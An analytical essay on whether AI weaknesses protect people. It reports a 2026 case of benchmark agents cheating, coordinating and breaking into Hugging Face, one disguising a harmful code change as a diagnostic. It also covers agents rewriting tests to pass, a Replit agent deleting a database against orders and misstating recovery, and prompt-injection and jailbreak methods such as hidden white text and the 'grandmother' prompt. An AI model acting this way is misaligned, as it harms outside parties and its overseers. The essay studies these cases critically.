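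The agents wasted most of their effort on these failures, but this hardly hindered them because their total effort was enormous. When one of them found something useful, it told the others, and hundreds could use the discovery within hours. METR counted 533 agents that were already active in the group before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single server to having administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems.

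These agents were very good at hacking and found previously unknown flaws in commercial software. A model without that skill could not have broken in, so a lack of hacking ability would protect against this kind of harm. But the agents' poor judgment, false beliefs about the test and lack of a coherent plan did not protect anyone, and people usually cite weaknesses like these when they call AI harmless.

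### Why an agent that is stuck may cheat

The agents' inability to solve some tasks may also have helped cause the attack. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators believe that many of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks are 22% of the total, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the discussions.

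Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. At least one refused to take part and a few limited what they did, but most carried on. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some treated alerting someone as outside their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone.

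OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In May one agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files that it couldn't open without internet access, and it tried to get round the restriction. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent gave itself control of the computer and changed the time. The training system rewarded solutions like this because they met the stated goal, which made the model more likely to try them again. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

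*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) had already measured a similar tendency in a simpler setting. It takes programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the automatic tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can then pass only by violating the instructions, for example by rewriting the tests, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version, and more capable models generally cheated more. In another version, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

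After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked computers outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level when the models ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the sparse set-up it uses for research models. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the result agrees with ImpossibleBench's finding that cheating depends heavily on the conditions in which a model works.

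The tasks in ImpossibleBench can't be solved honestly, so the benchmark doesn't directly show that weakness leads to cheating. But a model that lacks the skill for a task is in much the same position as one whose task is impossible. It will cheat successfully only if it can't carry out the intended solution but can carry out a forbidden one, and uneven ability makes this combination likely. More capable models would get stuck less often, but they would also have more ways to cheat, and people will still give them tasks that turn out to be impossible.

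### Other agents that overstepped

In 122 runs of its own cyber tests, AISI found 19 actions by AI agents that it had not sanctioned. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about one in 12. If that rate held elsewhere, someone who ran such agents 20 times would have a better than 80% chance of seeing at least one run with an unsanctioned action. An unsanctioned action may do no damage, though, so this rate doesn't measure how often agents cause harm.

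On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Nobody knows the true number, because these are only the cases that someone noticed and chose to report.

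### Did the agents only do what they were told?

Yann LeCun, who thinks language models are too limited to threaten humanity, blames the year's incidents on the people who ran the tests. In an interview with *Fortune*, relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents, "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable".

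LeCun is largely right about the sandboxes. OpenAI had given many agents the same login details for a shared internal service, and it restarted its tests on 7 July although agents had already taken over that service once. It now accepts that it needed several independent barriers. But the agents also used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, so fixing every known problem would not have been enough to contain them. OpenAI also says that the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, which supports LeCun's view that the break-in was preventable.

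His claim that the agents did exactly what people asked is harder to defend. The agents were instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

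The agents also began helping one another cheat, an aim that nobody had given them. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, in order to gather information for the others. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents when it gave them a tool for doing so, and it thinks the behaviour spread from that training.

LeCun may mean more loosely that OpenAI wanted its agents to break into things and score well, and that they tried to. If so, he has a good answer to anyone who calls the break-in a machine rebellion. METR found that the agents reasoned very little about how to hide from people, as opposed to automatic checks. The clearest exceptions were small, such as a harmful change to Hugging Face's code that an agent had labelled a routine diagnostic.

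But if LeCun is right, limited systems did real harm without any hostile intent. Hugging Face's safety then depended on how well OpenAI contained its agents, because the agents' limits were not enough to protect it. This is compatible with his view that language models won't wipe out humanity, but it doesn't support the broader claim that they are harmless. Calling such incidents "preventable" is reassuring only if companies actually prevent them, and LeCun himself told *Fortune* that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

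### Does good behaviour in weak systems carry over to strong ones?

People also argue that because today's limited systems usually behave well, stronger ones will too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how this reasoning could go wrong in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined AI systems causing accidents through poor judgment, such as a driverless truck crash, with each smarter generation causing fewer. People would reasonably conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Developers would then test a very advanced system in a sealed environment, see it behave well for a long time, and release it.

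Bostrom objects that the test can't distinguish a system that shares our aims from one that doesn't. A system with conflicting aims has just as much reason to behave well during the test if it is clever enough to realise that people would shut it down for misbehaving. It would behave well until people could no longer stop it, then pursue its own aims, a sudden change Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". If both kinds of system always pass, a pass shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which kind they have.

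This argument is about what could happen with a system that plans far ahead, and it doesn't show how likely such a system is. The agents in July did not behave like that. They wrote their plans to cheat in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and METR isn't sure why they seemed so unconcerned about this. Their carelessness made the investigation much easier, but more capable agents may not be as careless.

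A milder version of the problem can arise without deception. In OpenAI's experiment, changing the software and instructions around its models made them attack outside computers far less often. Someone who had watched the models only in the product's set-up would have learned little about what they did in the research set-up. Greater ability also changes a model's situation by making new actions possible. A model that can't get out of its sandbox looks the same as one that could get out but never tries. Developers will learn which kind they have only after the model becomes able to leave, or if they test it in a sandbox that it can escape without doing harm.

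Bostrom was concerned with human survival, and none of the 2026 incidents shows that a treacherous turn on that scale is coming. The milder problem applies to harm on any scale, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Will early failures teach us enough?

One hopeful answer is that weak systems will fail first, while the damage is small, and that people will learn from these failures before stronger systems arrive. The months before the break-in are not encouraging. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the signs that the company missed, and OpenAI's report gives the dates:

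- In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service.
- By 26 May some agents had got onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at around that time.
- On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the same service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
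- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI closed the hole they had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents found another way out.

OpenAI's staff learned about one flaw each time, but the company's incident responders missed the importance of the agents' messages to one another. The company reacted much more strongly after the break-in. It stopped using the research model, shut down the test and let outsiders investigate. In this case, at least, OpenAI learned more from the larger failure than from the smaller ones.

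In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures might make AI's first failure worse by postponing it until AI is more powerful. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip, nobody should give it to her, because she would only fall from higher up. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the Hugging Face break-in doesn't count as one.

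Their argument has four premises:

1. A failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power at which we should expect the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and challenge people who value safety work to say which premise is false. An optimist might reject the first premise, arguing that safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision while destruction requires none. Even if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grew equally fast, chance would eventually put harm ahead for a while.

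A simple example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose that a failure does 10% more damage for every year that it comes later, and that safety work cuts the chance of a failure from 20% to 10% a year. If the danger never ends, a failure will eventually happen with or without safety work, and safety work makes the expected damage of the first one six times as large. If the danger instead lasts only ten years, because people then find a lasting way to control AI, safety work raises the chance of avoiding failure altogether from 11% to 35%. It also reduces the expected damage by about a fifth, even though any failure that does happen tends to come later and be worse.

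The calculation also counts only the first failure. That makes sense for the climber, because her fall ends the climb. But if companies kept building stronger systems after a disaster, there could be more disasters, and halving the yearly chance of one would halve the total expected damage. So the argument works only if the first failure changes what happens next, either because it kills everyone or because the survivors learn from it and stop or change course. Anyone who would rather have the failure early is relying on people to learn from it, and OpenAI's two months of missed warnings are a reason to doubt that they would.

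Cappelen and colleagues consider a reply that uses learning to defend safety work instead. If the climber learns little from a small fall and a lot from a broken ankle, then postponing the first failure could make it more serious, and so more instructive. OpenAI's reaction to the break-in fits this pattern, but more than 10,000 deaths is a very high toll for a lesson, and nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

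People can also try to learn more from small failures. Monitoring agents' reasoning and investigating break-ins makes early failures easier to see, so this kind of safety work is less like the climber's chalk. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. If that had been normal practice in May, the first notes that agents left for one another might have prompted an investigation before any of the agents reached Hugging Face.

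## Can a model's weaknesses cause the harm themselves?

OpenAI's agents needed great skill at hacking to break into Hugging Face, but some harms come from a model's weaknesses alone. A made-up court ruling can mislead a judge, and one careless command can erase a company's records. The fourth premise of the argument from weakness is that such harms don't happen or are too small to matter.

### The case against "Mediocre AI"

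In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, agreed with Yann LeCun that they are an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence. But he drew the opposite conclusion about safety.

Marcus wrote that in the near term he was worried about "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that many people use and that have access to things that matter. He argued that power matters most, and that it often comes down to access, because ordinary people have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history without being geniuses. In principle, an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. So a model could do great damage without being clever if people gave it enough access, and companies were already trying to do that. One had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool.

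The argument shows that great harm doesn't require great intelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone will give a model the access it would need. The idiot is dangerous only because he already has the codes, and governments are careful about who gets them. Noah Smith assumed such care in 2023 when he wrote that nobody sensible would let a chatbot launch missiles. He and Marcus both thought the models were poor, so they disagreed mainly about how careful people would be. Marcus admitted he had no idea how likely a disaster was.

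People have since given agents a lot of access. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, acts on its owner's behalf without waiting for a prompt. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, including email, calendar, files and programs. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, Marcus warned that people were trusting an error-prone system with their passwords and advised them not to use it. He compared it to AutoGPT, an agent that became popular in 2023 but worked so badly that people lost patience with it within weeks, which he thought had prevented a lot of trouble.

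That comparison complicates his argument, because people soon stop using a system that nearly always fails, and it can't do much harm. A system that works well enough for people to rely on but still makes serious mistakes can do more harm, so some improvement can make an unreliable system more dangerous.

By October 2026 Marcus wanted the US government to withdraw internet-connected agents from sale until companies could fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes" (*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, 2026). A month earlier, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he had told readers not to worry about human extinction by 2030. These positions are consistent because he thinks that today's AI is too limited to wipe us out and that its limits also make it unsafe to sell.

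In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, says he thinks models cheat, flatter and give overconfident wrong answers because companies train them to score well on imperfect measures, such as users' approval or the share of simple tasks completed. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control, and he wants companies to build narrower systems with carefully chosen measures of success. If he is right, these weaknesses won't necessarily shrink as models become more capable, because the training that improves their scores also produces the weaknesses.

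### Harm from systems that did not work

Researchers had documented harm from faulty AI before chatbots became popular. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complained that scholars and officials usually assume AI products work and then debate whether it is ethical to use them. They searched a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology's own failure had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into four classes:

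| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do the job with the data that exists | Software that claims to predict criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | The design is wrong, the work is careless or a safeguard is missing | Idaho's formula for disabled people's Medicaid support, built after its makers had thrown out two-thirds of the records as faulty |
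| Post-deployment failures | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its makers did not plan for | A Google search feature that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do |
| Communication failures | The seller exaggerates or misdescribes what the product can do | Amazon promoted face recognition to police at a lower confidence setting than it later said they should use |

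Some of these failures hurt thousands of people. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to sit their English exam. It classed about 34,000 of 58,459 tests (58%) as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests classed as invalid, the system wrongly accused roughly 300 to 10,000 people.

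In both cases the system did harm because a powerful institution acted on its output. This fits Marcus's claim that access matters more than intelligence, since MIDAS was far less intelligent than a modern chatbot but had the state's authority behind it.

Nearly all of the 283 cases involve older and simpler technology than language models, and a collection of failures can't show how often AI fails. The classes still seem to apply to language models, since the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced them in its discussion of general-purpose AI.

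Raji and colleagues also dismissed fears of losing control of a superintelligent machine as "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can become too capable. They therefore accepted that weakness protects us from one danger, but they were not optimists, since they also documented the damage weakness causes elsewhere.

### Errors that people trust

Language models invent court decisions, and people then cite those decisions to judges. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of legal cases in which generative AI produced made-up content, usually false citations. It had 149 cases in early June 2025, 39 of them new in May, according to eDiscovery Today (2025). On 4 June 2026, the total was 1,545, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

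Models improved a great deal over that year, yet the recorded cases rose tenfold. The rise doesn't mean that models made up more citations per question, since more people may have used them, judges may have become more suspicious, and Charlotin may have found cases he had missed. The database also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. But the rise shows why better models don't automatically mean less harm. The number of harmful errors depends on how often people use a model, how often it is wrong and how often nobody catches the mistake. If the error rate halves while use grows twentyfold, people have ten times as many errors to catch.

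Better models can also make people check less. Suppose a lawyer knows her chatbot invents 20% of its citations, so she checks 99% of them. Out of every 1,000 citations, about 2 false ones reach the judge. She then switches to a model that invents only 2%, and because she trusts it more, she checks only half. Now 10 in every 1,000 are false and reach the judge. These numbers are made up, and a careful lawyer would go on checking everything. They illustrate how a more reliable model can still do more damage if people's trust in it grows faster than its reliability.

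Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a more controlled test, on medical advice, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Using ten scenarios, they asked 1,298 people what condition the patient might have and what the patient should do. They randomly assigned people either to use one of three chatbots or to use any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people who chose their own sources.

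The models mostly had the necessary medical knowledge, but ordinary people couldn't get it out of them. Beginners in the virus laboratory trial had a similar problem, and in that case it helped protect the public. Patients at home, however, miss out on a benefit that seemed likely from the test scores.

Bean and colleagues did not show that chatbots made anyone sicker. Their study used invented situations and models from 2024. People who used the chatbots chose the right action about as often as people who did not. Harm would follow if patients trusted a chatbot more than their other sources, or if a health service replaced its staff with a chatbot because of its exam results.

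### Errors with the power to act

An agent can act on its own mistake immediately, whereas a chatbot's mistake does nothing until a person acts on it. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service that helps people build software, reportedly deleted a live company database. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but he tried anyway and recovered it. If he had trusted the agent, its second error would have made the loss permanent.

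*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports of incidents and security flaws involving AI agents and similar systems. It counts harm only when someone suffered a real consequence, not when researchers merely demonstrated a weakness. In 92 of the records something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those caused harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that these figures are not failure rates, because people rarely report accidents that had no effect and nobody knows how many agents are running without trouble.

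Their catalogue also shows a gap in how researchers test agents. InjecAgent, a well-known security test, contains 1,054 cases, all involving an attacker who tries to trick the agent, so a model could pass them all and still delete a database by accident.

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt that tells AI systems where to find useful information. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. On 120 sites, the files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered, so anyone could have registered them and added malicious code. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded harmless packages that would contact their server when a computer ran them,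 and the first contact came within an hour.

These companies had published faulty instructions without any attacker tricking them, and an AI agent probably followed the instructions without checking who had written the package. A careful programmer might have made the same mistake, but an agent can make it on many machines in an afternoon.

### Text that takes over a model

Prompt injection exploits this trust in written text. An attacker plants text in something that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys it as if the user had written it. In *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, Marcus and Hamiel describe hiding the instructions in white letters on a white background, where a person won't notice them but a model will. According to Fortune (2025), critical weaknesses that allowed such attacks were found during 2025 in coding tools from Cursor, GitHub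 and Google. Kumar and colleagues describe a test in which a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. They found no evidence that a customer was harmed.

Official bodies are pessimistic about a complete fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these attacks "particularly difficult to defend against" because they arrive in outside material that neither the user nor the developer controls. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to stop them completely. In *LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones*, Marcus quotes a Microsoft paper's more general claim that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

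The philosopher Raphaël Millière had offered an explanation two years before the Cyber Security Centre's warning. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, uses the term "prompt injection" broadly, so it also covers jailbreaks, in which users write prompts that talk a model out of its own safety rules. He traces the problem to in-context learning, or learning from the prompt, and his argument has three main steps:

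1. In-context learning works somewhat like a short burst of training. Experiments on small models suggest that a model adjusts its predictions to the examples in its prompt in much the way that training adjusts it to data, although nothing in the model changes permanently.
2. Safety training makes a model less likely to behave badly, but leaves the ability to do so in place. In one study, further training on only 100 harmful questions and answers made a model break its rules more than 99% of the time in tests.
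3. So if the right text works like a little more training, it can undo the safety training for as long as the model is reading it.

He adds that attackers can exploit a model's good qualities. In a well-known example, a user asked a chatbot to play his late grandmother, who used to help him fall asleep by describing how to make napalm. The chatbot's training to be helpful overrode its training to be harmless.

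Millière concludes that developers can't easily remove this weakness without damaging the ability that makes language models useful. He acknowledges that the first step of his argument relies mostly on toy models and might not hold for real ones, so his account explains why a fix is hard but doesn't prove that none exists. Applying it to planted text requires only a small further step, because a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page in the same stream of text and can pick up a task from either.

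If he is right, the University of Bath's reassuring argument about in-context learning also implies a risk. Tayyar Madabushi argued that models are controllable because they need clear instructions, but a model that depends on instructions may also follow those of anyone whose text reaches it. Tools may make this worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models used as chatbots.

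Making models harder to fool would give only limited protection, because one planted text can reach many agents. If it fooled one agent in 10,000 and a million agents read it, about 100 would follow its instructions.

### Why one model's errors do not average out

When many people make independent mistakes, the total is fairly predictable. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a clerk who makes one decision a day and gets it wrong 5% of the time. On a typical day about 50 clerks get it wrong, and the number is nearly always between 30 and 70. Now suppose all 1,000 offices instead ask the same model, which is also wrong 5% of the time and on any given day gives every office the same answer. On about 95 days out of 100 no office makes a mistake, and on the other five all 1,000 do, so the average is still 50 errors a day.

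Real cases fall between these extremes, because offices ask different questions and use different models. The typical distance of a day's total from the average is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

where *n* is the number of offices, *p* is the chance of an error and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two offices, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With 1,000 offices and a 5% error rate, the result is about 7 when the errors are independent. It rises to about 69 when the correlation is only 0.1, so a small amount of shared error makes very bad days much more likely.

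Days with many errors matter because some kinds of harm grow faster than the number of errors. A hospital system can probably cope with 50 wrong decisions, but 1,000 at once might be more than its staff can correct. Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Two independent checkers who are each wrong 5% of the time will both be wrong in about one case in 400, but two copies of a model with the same error rate may both be wrong in one case in 20.

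MIDAS is an example of this pattern. The faulty system falsely accused more than 20,000 people, while a prejudiced or careless official might have falsely accused dozens.

Agents that read one another's messages could spread an error further. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 770,000 active agents by late January 2026, many of them running on OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) warned that if someone hid instructions in a post, millions of agents might act on them automatically. Nobody has reported an attack that succeeded on that scale.

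One advantage of shared errors is that a company can fix them for every user at once by correcting its model, whereas retraining 1,000 clerks takes much longer. But someone first has to notice the error, which is harder when every office gives the same wrong answer, because there is no different answer to compare it with.

### How large can such harm get?

The worst well-documented cases involve deaths, although the systems were not language models. Raji and colleagues cite two fatal crashes, one of an Uber test car that failed to recognise a pedestrian and one of a Tesla that failed to recognise a truck. American investigators blamed missing safeguards, including inadequate warnings to drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel. The clear cases involving language models and agents are less serious, such as false citations and lost data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026)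 describes another, in which a customer bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral because he relied on an Air Canada chatbot.

Claims about catastrophic harm usually concern weapons and infrastructure. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons because frontier AI is "not reliable enough" (Fortune, 2026). He told WBUR (2026) that the models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. The robotics professor Missy Cummings warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that military use of such systems would kill both civilians and the army's own soldiers. Amodei had reasons to stress the limits because he was in a dispute with his customer, but company heads rarely call their own products unreliable. The US military still used Claude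 during the war on Iran, according to Fortune (2026).

These warnings come from people who know the technology, but they don't document an error that killed anyone. In an opinion article for Random Lengths News, the media scholar Nolan Higdon goes further, saying that a US missile strike that killed over 100 girls at an Iranian school "is widely believed" to have resulted from an AI error. That many people believe this isn't evidence that it is true. If an investigation confirmed it, it would be by far the deadliest known mistake by such a system.

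In *Code Red for Humanity?* (2026), Marcus describes simulated nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, ran with several models. According to press reports, models chose the nuclear option in 95% of cases. That is a good reason to keep them away from such decisions, but it is weaker evidence of what a government would do with their advice. A model that escalates in a war game may also be playing to win, which is a different problem from making a mistake.

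Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that we should worry most about "incomplete intelligences" with narrow aims and access to critical infrastructure, which may harm us because they don't know any better. The article compares the likely result to WannaCry, malicious software that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Such harm would be very serious, but large parts of the world would barely notice it, and the article does not expect it to threaten human survival. The article's claim is also a forecast, and people carried out the WannaCry attack.

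Sceptics can reply that most of the documented harm was local and reversible. Lemkin recovered his database, and a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate its customer. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that most of the recent agent incidents at AI companies are not known to have caused real-world harm. This is a good reply to anyone who cites these cases as evidence of a coming catastrophe.

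It gives much weaker support to the claim that weak AI is safe. Brian Russell's name was cleared, but only after two years and a bankruptcy, and nobody can reverse a fatal crash. The records also leave out harm that nobody traced to a model, such as harm to a patient who stayed at home because a chatbot told her not to worry.

When the damage could be reversed, it was usually because someone had kept a backup, a judge had checked a citation or a court had heard an appeal. The model provided none of these protections, so people can't count on them when they use it elsewhere. A missile strike can't be undone, and a power station may have no spare to switch to while engineers look for the fault.

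The fourth premise holds up better for human extinction. A model's blunder could kill nearly everyone only if people had given the model control of something as destructive as a large nuclear arsenal and removed everyone who might stop it. An error-prone system is also unlikely to defend its mistakes against people trying to correct them. The philosopher Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, agrees that unreliability protects us from a sudden AI takeover for now. He worries more about the slower harm of companies reorganising human work to suit systems that still can't be trusted to do it.

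## What is the best case that limits do provide protection?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made perhaps the most careful case for calm. They think people can avoid putting unreliable AI in charge of anything enormously destructive, and first argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

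They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, because these transformed society slowly and people stayed in control of them. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that the two of them are not AI sceptics. They don't expect progress to stop soon, and the future they describe includes AI far more advanced than today's. Yann LeCun's argument holds only if language models stay weak, while theirs depends on people keeping AI under control as it improves. Unreliability helps because it gives people a reason to be careful.

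### How unreliability could slow the danger

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between inventing a method such as language models, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Each stage takes time, so a jump in a model's abilities doesn't cause an equal jump in its effects. Unreliability is one cause of delay. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they ask readers to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. A company using a model that unreliable has to have a person check its work. If most companies do this, models will gain authority gradually, and people will see many of the models' mistakes while the stakes are still low.

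Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks it gets, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model might be excellent at accounting and still be unable to move any money because the bank never gave it access to the accounts. They expect businesses to have strong incentives not to deploy AI without enough oversight, and they want regulators to strengthen those incentives where necessary.

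A final argument is that defences adapt. When the internet allowed malicious software to spread by itself, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) calls this capacity to withstand and adapt to harm "resilience". For years, automatic tools that anyone can download have been better than people at finding some software flaws. Defenders gained a lot from these tools because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

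*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects that Kapoor and Narayanan infer that AI resembles past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. The objection is fair, because something unprecedented could also arrive gradually. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. Someone could accept their median and still think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, which would be far too high to ignore.

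### What changed after the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which complicates the distinction between capability and power. An accounting model can't give itself access to a bank's money, but a model that is good at hacking may be able to, because hacking is a capability that lets a system take power nobody gave it.

Kapoor and Narayanan responded that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology). They tried to reconcile the views of AI safety researchers, who mostly saw a failure of alignment, and security professionals, who mostly saw a company neglecting basic precautions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes the second view in *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* (AI Now Institute). She says that basic engineering practices could have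 prevented the break-in, and that talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented it, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they say controlling agents is not a solved problem. They think people will be able to control more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in better methods, turn existing research into usable tools, and change how AI companies are run so that staff use those tools. They are cautiously optimistic that this work can keep pace with AI.

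In April 2025 they had written that keeping control would require no "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". The two positions are compatible, since steady research and a liability law may be neither drastic nor a breakthrough. But the later essay makes clearer that the protection depends on work not yet done.

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers examining exaggerated environmental fears, are less worried about misalignment. They argue that every high-profile incident happened in tests designed to push models to their limits, much as test pilots push a new aircraft, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. The comparison is weak in one respect, because test flights aren't supposed to harm outsiders, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Their argument also relies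 on safeguards rather than on the models' limits, so while it may show that companies can use AI safely, it doesn't show that weak AI is safe.

### Do institutions wait for reliability?

If unreliability slows adoption, business surveys should show it. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. If the share instead kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would take less than three.

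That is faster than "decades", but Kapoor and Narayanan mean the time AI will take to transform the economy, and a firm can count as a user without changing much. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) fits their view better. It found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Neither survey shows how much of the delay is due to unreliability rather than cost, training or habit.

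The McKinsey figures support the economic argument more than the safety argument. Unreliability would protect people only if it made companies wait to give agents access to important systems. Large firms seem to be expanding that access before most companies see a return, and an agent can delete its owner's records even if it makes no money.

Institutions have sometimes insisted on reliability. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. In other cases, institutions have adopted systems without waiting for evidence that they were reliable. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals had installed a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. That year, researchers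 at the University of Michigan reported that the system had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed the condition. Michigan's unemployment agency and Britain's Home Office also acted on faulty systems, as described earlier.

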